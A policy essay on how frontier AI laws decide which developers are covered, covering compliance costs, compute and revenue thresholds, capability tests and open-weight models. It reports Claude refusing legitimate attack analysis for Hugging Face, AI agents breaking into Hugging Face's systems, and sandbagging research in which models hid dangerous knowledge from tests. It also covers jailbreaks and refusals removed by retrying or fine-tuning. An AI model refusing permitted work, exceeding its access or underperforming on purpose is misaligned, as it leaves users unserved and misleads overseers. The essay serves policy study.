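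Legislators can ease the burden on smaller firms by raising the revenue threshold at which the rules apply. If compliance costs each covered firm a fixed $10 million, the firm just above the threshold spends the largest share of its revenue on it. That share is 2 percent with a threshold of $500 million and 0.2 percent with a threshold of $5 billion, the one the FRONTIER Act uses for its top tier. But a higher threshold also exempts more companies that might build something dangerous.

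It may be better to shrink F, for example through the pooled funding that Anthropic has suggested for evaluators. Charging every covered developer the same percentage of revenue would turn part of F into v. Suppose evaluation makes up $6 million of the $10 million, and the challenger and the leader in the table pay for both evaluations through such a levy. The challenger's burden falls from 1.7 percent to about 0.7 percent, the leader's rises from 0.03 percent to 0.05 percent, and both companies still get the full evaluation. Because the levy would help challengers and add little to a leading developer's costs, that developer's support or opposition would be a fair indication of whether it minds having competitors.

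Compliance costs can't be measured as a share of revenue for a laboratory that sells nothing yet. Under Anthropic's framework, such a company would have duties only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, so a compliance cost of $10 million would be less than 1 percent of its research spending.

Europe has run into the same problem, and the Commission has accepted that companies growing out of the small-firm category need a smooth transition, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The EU has now extended relief, including lighter documentation, to firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Eunews (2025) reports an estimated saving of at least €225 million a year from the simpler documentation. The change helps many firms, but one with 800 employees still doesn't qualify, just as one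 with 300 didn't before.

### Costs outside the compliance budget

Some of the cost falls on companies that a law does not cover. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would put the lightest requirements on firms that only use other companies' AI tools. But a developer that has 72 hours to report an incident will want its business customers to tell it within a day. It can write that into their contracts, along with a duty to keep logs and a promise to cover the developer's losses. A bank can negotiate over these terms, but a five-person start-up will probably have to accept them.

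Duties on developers can also save their customers money. European firms with high-risk systems have trouble getting the information they need to comply, especially when they build on open-source models, according to *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025). If 1,000 customers each spent $10,000 testing the same model, they would spend $10 million in total. A published test that cost the developer $1 million could replace much of that work, but an estimate that counted only the developer's costs would miss the customers' savings.

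Investors may react to what a regulator could do, even if it never does it. Amuse on X, the newsletter that criticised the FRONTIER Act, argues that an order to stop development would finish a small developer, because its investors and engineers would leave before it could win an appeal. That is plausible, and an investor who expects it will offer less money from the start. Nobody has measured the effect for AI. Industry leaders in Europe point out that the EU attracts only about 7.5 percent of the world's AI investment, but most of the AI Act's duties have not begun, and Europe has other disadvantages, such as expensive energy. (The cost of waiting for an approval is a separate matter and could be larger than any of these.)

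Uncertainty about the law is better documented. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports on an official survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the AI Act early. Of the 44 that replied, 75 percent complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30 percent cited uncertainty about the law's scope and the applicable rules as a difficulty, and only 12 percent cited a shortage of resources. The samples are small and the firms chose to take part, but the answers suggest that stating clearly who is exempt might help small firms more than reducing their paperwork again.

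Postponing a rule can also create uncertainty. The German AI Association (2026), which speaks for AI companies, welcomed the plan to postpone the high-risk rules but objected that companies could not plan if the Commission could trigger the start. The law that the EU adopted in June has fixed dates, but a firm that had hired consultants to meet the original deadline of August 2026 had already spent the money.

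### The missing figures

The most useful figure would be what developers actually spend on compliance. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied for more than a year, and developers have written safety documents to comply with SB 53, so the invoices and timesheets exist. Regulators could require each covered developer to report its staff hours and outside bills for every duty, separating out work it would have done anyway. Someone would have to audit the reports, because a company that dislikes a rule has reason to exaggerate its cost, and one that wants its rivals to face the rule has reason to understate it. Because so few firms are covered, the regulator would also have to publish ranges instead of exact figures, or competitors could work out one another's budgets.

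Evaluators could publish their fees. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the market for assessors every year, and the Office could also collect data on prices and the size of each customer.

The European Commission could measure these costs properly by surveying firms of every size in 2027, before the high-risk rules begin, and again two years later, then comparing firms that the rules cover with similar ones that they don't. It would also need to find people whom a survey of existing companies would miss, such as founders who sold their companies early or dropped a product after reading the law. Investors and start-up incubators could identify many of them.

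## Deciding who is covered: compute, revenue, spending and capability

All three American states with laws on frontier models exempt small companies from most or all of the duties. A threshold based on company size will miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Basing it on risk instead will catch that firm, but requires testing many models that turn out to be harmless.

So far, most legislators have used something easier to count than risk, usually computing power or money.

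### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before it starts. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that American laws use.

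Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best first filter regulators have. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and an outsider can check a developer's compute figure against the chips it used and how long it ran them. A company that cuts its compute to escape the rule will usually end up with a worse model. A compute threshold also exempts most small firms without a separate size test, because compute is expensive. But Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to pick out models for a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

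Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, is much more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model outperformed Falcon 180B, released only seven months earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute by the formula above. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

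Hooker's objection gets stronger as a threshold ages. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a model needs C₀ today, an equally good one will need this much after t months:

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Eight months later, another developer could produce the same ability with 10^26 FLOP, which no longer exceeds the American threshold. After about three years, 10^25 would be enough. The estimate is rough (the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months), and it concerns general language performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly. Meanwhile ordinary models keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more harmless models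 every year while missing some dangerous ones.

It can also miss specialised models. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data for general use, so they would not cover a model trained only on the genomes of viruses, no matter how much compute it took. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

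### Models made from other models

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It can give a small model abilities that took far more compute to develop in the large one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model. The small model then solved 73 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

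New York's original RAISE Act covered some distilled models, according to PYMNTS. The amended version doesn't mention distillation, and neither do the definitions in the California and Illinois laws. A developer can therefore copy much of a covered model's ability into one that these laws don't cover. One reason to leave distillation out is that people also use it to turn large models into harmless translation tools.

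Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Many companies take an open-weight model and train it a little more, and the law has to specify whose model the result is. The California and New York laws count the compute the developer itself has used, so a start-up that adds 10^22 FLOP to a model somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26 is clearly below their thresholds. The start-up would probably also be exempt under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, but these count the original training run towards the model's total and are less explicit that the developer must have done all of the computing itself. An earlier amendment in the Illinois General Assembly dealt expressly with people who make modified versions, but the enacted law has no such clause.

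SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set the threshold for fine-tuning a model it already covered at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million, according to the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In Europe, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally hold someone who modifies a model responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Neither threshold measures how the modification changes what the model does. Training a model to stop refusing questions about weapons takes much less compute than teaching it a new language.

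### Money and users

To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and $100 million in training costs. The cost threshold was meant to exclude small companies' models, as Inside Global Tech explains. Developers had to calculate the cost using the average market price of cloud computing, so a company with cheap chips could not report a lower cost. But the market price falls over time. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which rose with inflation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP now costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, on the estimate given earlier, so SB 1047 would already have stopped covering such models. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference, because models trained with that much compute cost even less.

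Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts, and it shows who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger. California counts all of a company's revenue, including that of affiliates under common control, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a "large" developer. Safe Superintelligence would not be, because it sells nothing. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become large until January 2028.

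A threshold based on research spending would cover a laboratory with no sales, but companies can argue about what counts as research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to prevent this by counting all spending on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company classifies it. Oddly, this means a company that spends heavily on security and testing reaches the threshold sooner than one that neglects them.

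Coverage also depends on whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or". Anthropic's proposal would cover a company with enough revenue or enough research spending. The FRONTIER Act requires both for its upper tiers. A laboratory that spent $9 billion a year and kept its models for its own research would therefore avoid the bill's safety framework and audit requirements, even though Amodei and others are especially worried about AI that companies use internally to build better AI.

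The number of users measures how many people a faulty product could reach, so it is a sensible test for companion chatbots. It is a poor test for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one user is enough to cause the harm. The EU's AI Act lists the number of users among the criteria the Commission may consider, and presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

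### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of trying to classify their models. The law would cover any company that spends at least a set amount on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, such as how it guards its weights and uses unreleased models. A threshold for individual models also goes out of date whenever someone invents a new training method. Governments already supervise large banks and insurers as companies, without writing a separate rule for each loan.

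This approach would stop a company from avoiding the rules by keeping each model just under a compute line. It also suits new dangers, because the biggest spenders will probably encounter them first. It does much less once a dangerous model becomes cheap to build, because a small company could then build one and stay below the spending line.

### Capability tests

A capability test comes much closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would also cover a system that combines several models, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting a dangerous capability among them. Covered companies would have to give the government access but would not need approval to release anything.

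A capability threshold is difficult to apply because nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. A leading laboratory will have run the tests anyway, but a small developer may not know how.

A model that passes may also be more dangerous than it looks, because users might get better results with different instructions, extra tools or more training. Developers can also cheat by making a dangerous model score badly on the tests, so that a regulator who sees only the results would think it harmless. For *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed two leading models of the time to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while still scoring well on general questions. The researchers also trained models to hide the knowledge unless the user typed a password.

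### The lines in the laws

California's SB 53 sets two levels of duties. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is "large" and must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally.

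New York adopted almost the same coverage rule as California. The original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment instead defined large developers by California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

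The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same figures and has no exemption for universities. Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

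In both New York and Illinois, the main fines apply only to large developers. A small frontier developer that failed to report a serious incident would break the law but would not face the fine of up to $1 million that a large one would. This exemption is harder to defend than the others, because reporting an accident is a small burden and the public needs to know about it whoever caused it.

The EU has no revenue test for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its maker must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not remove these duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and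 it can change the threshold without a new law. Of the existing laws, this one comes closest to a rule based on the model rather than its maker, but someone has to notice a small developer's model before the Commission can designate it.

The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, has three tiers. All of them require a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the money tests include affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
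|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The figures usually given for the top tier match the bill, but the $5 billion is easy to mistake for annual revenue. Both amounts cover the same 36 months, so the revenue test averages about $1.7 billion a year. For a company just above that threshold, compliance costs of $10 million a year would be about 0.6 percent of revenue, three times the share at a threshold of $5 billion a year. The middle tier's revenue test averages only $17 million a year, far below the states' $500 million.

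The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill "risk-based" but explains that its tiers depend on the developer's size. One important power would apply regardless of size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including a tiny company's model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

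The bill's procedure for updating its thresholds has a serious flaw because officials could only raise them. They would review the thresholds at least every two years and try to cover the developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk, taking gains in efficiency into account. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, the compute threshold should fall, but only Congress could lower it. The one-way rule addresses critics' concern that thresholds will gradually fall until they cover start-ups, but it prevents officials from making the adjustment that safety is most likely to require.

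### Five developers

To see how the lines work in practice, take five developers with these invented figures:

- A start-up with $5 million in revenue uses 10^22 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26.
- A university trains its own research model with 10^24 FLOP.
- A challenger has a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in yearly research spending.
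- A foreign developer releases an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $150 million to train. It has earned $300 million and spent $800 million on AI in each of the past three years.
- A leading laboratory has a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, $30 billion in yearly revenue and $20 billion in yearly research spending.

"Basic" and "full" in the table refer to the two levels in the state laws. The EU row shows only the duties for models with systemic risk.

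| Law or proposal | Start-up | University | Challenger | Foreign developer | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | No | Basic | Full |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | No | Basic | Full |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably not | No | No | Basic | Full |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | No | No | Middle tier | Top tier |
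| Anthropic's proposal | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the EU would place safety duties on the challenger. None of the American laws or proposals in the table would require the company to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal is low enough to include the model, but the proposal's financial tests exempt the company. If the challenger trained its next model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would have basic duties under the state laws. It would then also fall into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier after about two and a half years of spending at its present rate.

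Anthropic's proposal also exempts the foreign developer, which the rules in the other rows all cover. But that coverage may have little effect. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and a company with no office or money in the United States could ignore a fine.

The university is not covered because its model is small. If a private university with $2 billion in income trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, California and Illinois would probably treat it as a large developer, because they count tuition fees and hospital bills as revenue. New York would exempt its academic research. These results have little to do with how dangerous the model would be.

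California's legislators knew about this gap. In SB 53 they found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Putting off that legislation was reasonable in 2025, when the leading laboratories were the most likely to build something dangerous, but it becomes less reasonable as the cost of training falls.

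### A line that follows the model

A law could avoid the choice between exempting small firms and burdening all of them by testing in two stages, in the way that doctors use a cheap screening test to decide which patients need an expensive one. It might work like this:

1. Before release, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would take a short screening test for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. Specialised biological models would have a lower line. So would models distilled from, or made by modifying, a model already known to be dangerous.
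2. A model that scored below a set mark would have no further duties.
3. A model that scored above it would get a full evaluation by experts.
4. If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the developer would have to add safeguards, protect the weights and report incidents. These duties would be the same for a start-up as for Google.

Company size would still matter, but only in deciding who paid for the tests. Public money or a levy on the largest developers could cover them for developers with less than, say, $50 million in revenue. The levy would have a precedent, since New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws.

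Most of the developers in the table would have little to do. The start-up could rely on the original model's result unless it removed safeguards or added a dangerous skill. The university's model would be at the entry line, so a slightly larger one would need a free screening test. The challenger would have to take the test, which no American law requires of it now. The leading laboratory would do roughly what it does already.

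Suppose 1,000 models a year crossed the entry line and 20 of them were dangerous. Suppose also that a screening test cost $5,000 and a full evaluation $400,000, which is close to The Future Society's highest price for an outside evaluation. If screening caught 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones, 68 models would need full evaluation, 19 of them dangerous. Screening and evaluation together would cost about $32.2 million a year, compared with $400 million to evaluate every model fully. If six leading developers split the $32.2 million equally, each would pay about $5.4 million.

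One dangerous model a year would still get through. A stricter mark might catch 99 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless ones. That would send about 216 models for evaluation and add roughly $59 million to the cost, while cutting the number missed from 1 a year to 0.2. The stricter mark would be worth the money if each missed model did more than about $74 million of harm on average. All of these numbers are guesses. A regulator would have to measure the real error rates in a trial before giving the test legal force.

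### Gaming, cost and unreliable tests

Some developers would try to stay under the entry line. With a line as low as 10^24 FLOP, they would usually have to sell a much weaker model, so few would find it worthwhile. Distillation is a better way to cheat, because a developer can train on a dangerous model's outputs without disclosing it. Legislators could require developers to keep records of where their training data came from and punish concealment more heavily than failing the test.

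A developer could also train its model on the test questions, or train it to hide what it knows. Testers should keep the questions secret, change them often and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. After release, they could buy access like any other customer and check that the public version behaves like the one they tested. These measures would not catch every cheat, but a small developer with a harmless model gains nothing by cheating, since the honest result already exempts it from the law.

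The tests will also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Such dangers are most likely in the most capable models, so it makes sense to also keep a high compute threshold, above which every model gets the full evaluation whatever its screening score. The threshold would still apply to models, not companies. Some dangerous models, especially foreign ones, will escape any scheme. Anthropic's proposal pairs duties for developers with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, which would help wherever the attacker's model came from.

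Cost is a harder objection. A thirty-person firm with a dangerous model might get its tests free, but protecting the weights could cost it millions of dollars a year, and the law might put it out of business. The requirement would be a real barrier to entry and, unlike the present laws, would fall on small firms. The government could reduce the barrier by offering secure computing to developers whose models need protection. If the firm still could not afford the safeguards, the government would have to choose between losing a competitor and letting it release a dangerous model without them. The case for allowing the release is weak, since the firm could not pay for the damage either.

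Small developers with harmless models would lose some time. A two-day screening test would hardly matter, but a six-month queue would. The law could borrow OpenAI's idea and let a developer release its model if the testers miss the screening deadline. The same rule would be riskier for a model that the screen had already flagged.

The thresholds would need regular revision, and the leading developers would lobby over every change, since low thresholds would burden their rivals and high ones would exempt their own models. A fixed formula would give them less to lobby about. For instance, every six months the regulator could set the entry line at a tenth of the least compute used to train any model that a full evaluation had confirmed as dangerous. If that was 10^25 FLOP, the line would be 10^24. If somebody then built an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10^24, the line would drop to 3 × 10^23,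 and the regulator would have to pay for many more screening tests. The line could rise again if better defences, such as a vaccine, made an ability less dangerous. Someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, so the regulator should publish its reasons and enough of the results for outside scientists to check them.

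## How each kind of rule affects open-weight models

Most AI safety rules assume that a developer keeps control of its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard that somebody has beaten, and withdraw the model if all else fails. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers for good, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.)

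The safeguards inside the model are not secure either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals without retraining the model, by trying again a few times.

### What open weights offer and what they risk

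Open weights bring prices down. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculates that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and about $0.40 in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, credits them with much of the fall. This is plausible because any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, while OpenAI never has to compete with a discount seller of its own closed models. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while another company sold the same model for $0.18.

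Open-weight models also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or retire the hospital's copy. Researchers can study the weights directly, as some of AISI's own safety work requires. Meta still makes this case too.

According to The American Conservative, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company could not use Claude to analyse the attack because the model's safeguards blocked the work. It used an open-weight GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

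Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls that overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Closed models can also be exploited. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) in models from xAI and Google. But those companies can fix their hosted models, whereas Z.ai cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

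Most of the benefits of open-weight models come from ordinary abilities such as coding and answering questions, so a rule that held back only the few most dangerous models would preserve most of those benefits. Cybersecurity is the hard case because defenders need much the same skills as attackers.

### Which duties an open-weight developer can meet

An open-weight developer can test a model before release as well as anyone, but it has to test for more than the developer of a hosted model does. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and train it further, so the developer should try this itself first. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

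Disclosure is easy. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but nothing about open weights prevented it from writing one.

Incident reporting works only partly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot report incidents it never hears about. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, dealt with this by requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, and only if it involved the original model or a copy they controlled, according to the text in AGORA. Companies that host a copy, and their customers, would often know about an incident first. A law could require hosts to report as well.

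A duty to protect a model's weights makes sense until release, and OpenAI limits its proposal to unreleased weights. A law that required protection for as long as a model remained dangerous would in effect ban its open release. The two-stage scheme in the previous section would have this effect on any model that a full evaluation confirmed as dangerous.

A developer cannot shut down copies of its open-weight model on other people's computers. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for models and copies under the developer's control, and an analysis for the California State Assembly said that open-source users' downloads would contain no kill switch. The bill could still reach some of those copies, because it required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, whether the customer was training a model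 or running one.

The most contentious duty makes developers liable for later changes to their models. Under SB 1047, the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor certain modified versions would cause a catastrophe, and its testing had to cover what people could do by modifying the model. Anyone who fine-tuned the model using more computing power than a separate threshold became a developer with their own duties. Because of a drafting gap, the bill's list of modified versions, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's refusals costs far less.

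It is reasonable to hold a developer liable for cheap, predictable changes such as this one, because the developer can test for them. It is much less reasonable to hold it liable when a stranger spends $5 million teaching the model virology. Unlimited liability for both would make open release too risky for any company with money to lose.

### Marginal risk and the advice to wait

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. An analyst identifies a threat, assesses how serious it already is and how well current defences work, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to studies of phishing, disinformation,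 bioweapons and other misuse, and concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, gave similar advice in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with risk thresholds, and act if models crossed them.

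That was sensible in 2024, but the evidence has changed. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including the United States and Britain, called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking ability to well-meaning users. Officials now do much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but NTIA did not say how much risk would justify a restriction, so more monitoring alone will not settle whether to impose one.

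A marginal-risk test can also let risk build up when regulators apply it to one release after another. Suppose they allow any model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by less than 0.5 percentage points compared with the models already available, and each new model raises it by 0.2 points. Ten such models would all pass, and together they would raise the chance by 2 points.

Under SB 1047, a developer could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to somebody else's. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, but only if the source was not another covered model. But once an equally capable foreign model is public, blocking a domestic one makes hardly anybody safer. A regulator could measure added risk from a fixed date and exempt any model no more dangerous than one already available. Developers could then match a public model,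 but could not use it as a new baseline for small increases in risk.

### How far behind open models are

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well to the publication of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a Claude model that had come out 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days, the age of the Claude model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

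How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above every closed model but one on a newer index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to the programmer Simon Willison. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers train their models with public tests in mind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

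The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's tests included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The test networks had no active defenders, so the results show what a model can do against a weak target. An attempt cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

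A rule that binds only today's leading developers therefore delays criminals' access to advanced hacking ability by about half a year. Suppose that in January a leading laboratory's model became able to hack into power stations, and the law required the laboratory to keep strong safeguards on it. On Epoch AI's estimate, an open-weight model with the same ability would arrive in July or August, and the rule would not keep that ability from criminals after that. The delay is useful if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time.

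Slowing only the leaders could even reduce the time defenders have with a closed model before the open-weight one arrives. If rules delayed the leaders by three months and the followers not at all, a gap of six and a half months would shrink to three and a half, and the open-weight model would still arrive in July or August. This assumes that the followers do not depend on the leaders. If they learned mainly by distilling the leaders' models, slowing the leaders would slow them too. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the strength of Moonshot's July model mostly to the company's skill in scaling up known methods, which suggests that followers could keep advancing if the leaders slowed.

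Sacks argued that the July model showed the United States could not risk slowing itself down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The short lag is a good argument against a rule that slows only American leaders. It is also a reason to cover followers, since the most capable model that anyone can download without safeguards probably comes from one of them.

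### Where Europe's open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Those outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative there. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights do not reveal what data was used to train them.

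The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the conditions for the exemption. The developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or if it requires large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's licence for its Llama models did for services with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption, but it may sell optional support.

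The exemption ends entirely if the model poses a systemic risk. This is sensible because publishing weights provides transparency that can reasonably replace some documents, but does not make a dangerous model safer. The exemption depends on the licence and the model, so a large company can use it as easily as a small one.

Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, a company that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP to adapt it. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes responsible has to document only what it changed, but if the original model posed a systemic risk, the company takes on the full safety duties for the new one.

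SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at a fixed amount of compute, while the EU's threshold rises with the size of the original model. The EU's approach treats small and large models more equally, because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Neither threshold would cover a start-up that adapts a model for Portuguese law firms or a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result. A separate rule against knowingly distributing a dangerous model with its safeguards removed would cover the hobbyist but not the start-up.

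### Foreign developers and weights already in circulation

Most American rules would not have covered Z.ai, the developer of the leading open-weight model of June 2026, because it was too small. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, far below the states' $500 million threshold. Anthropic's proposal would also exempt it unless it spent enough on research.

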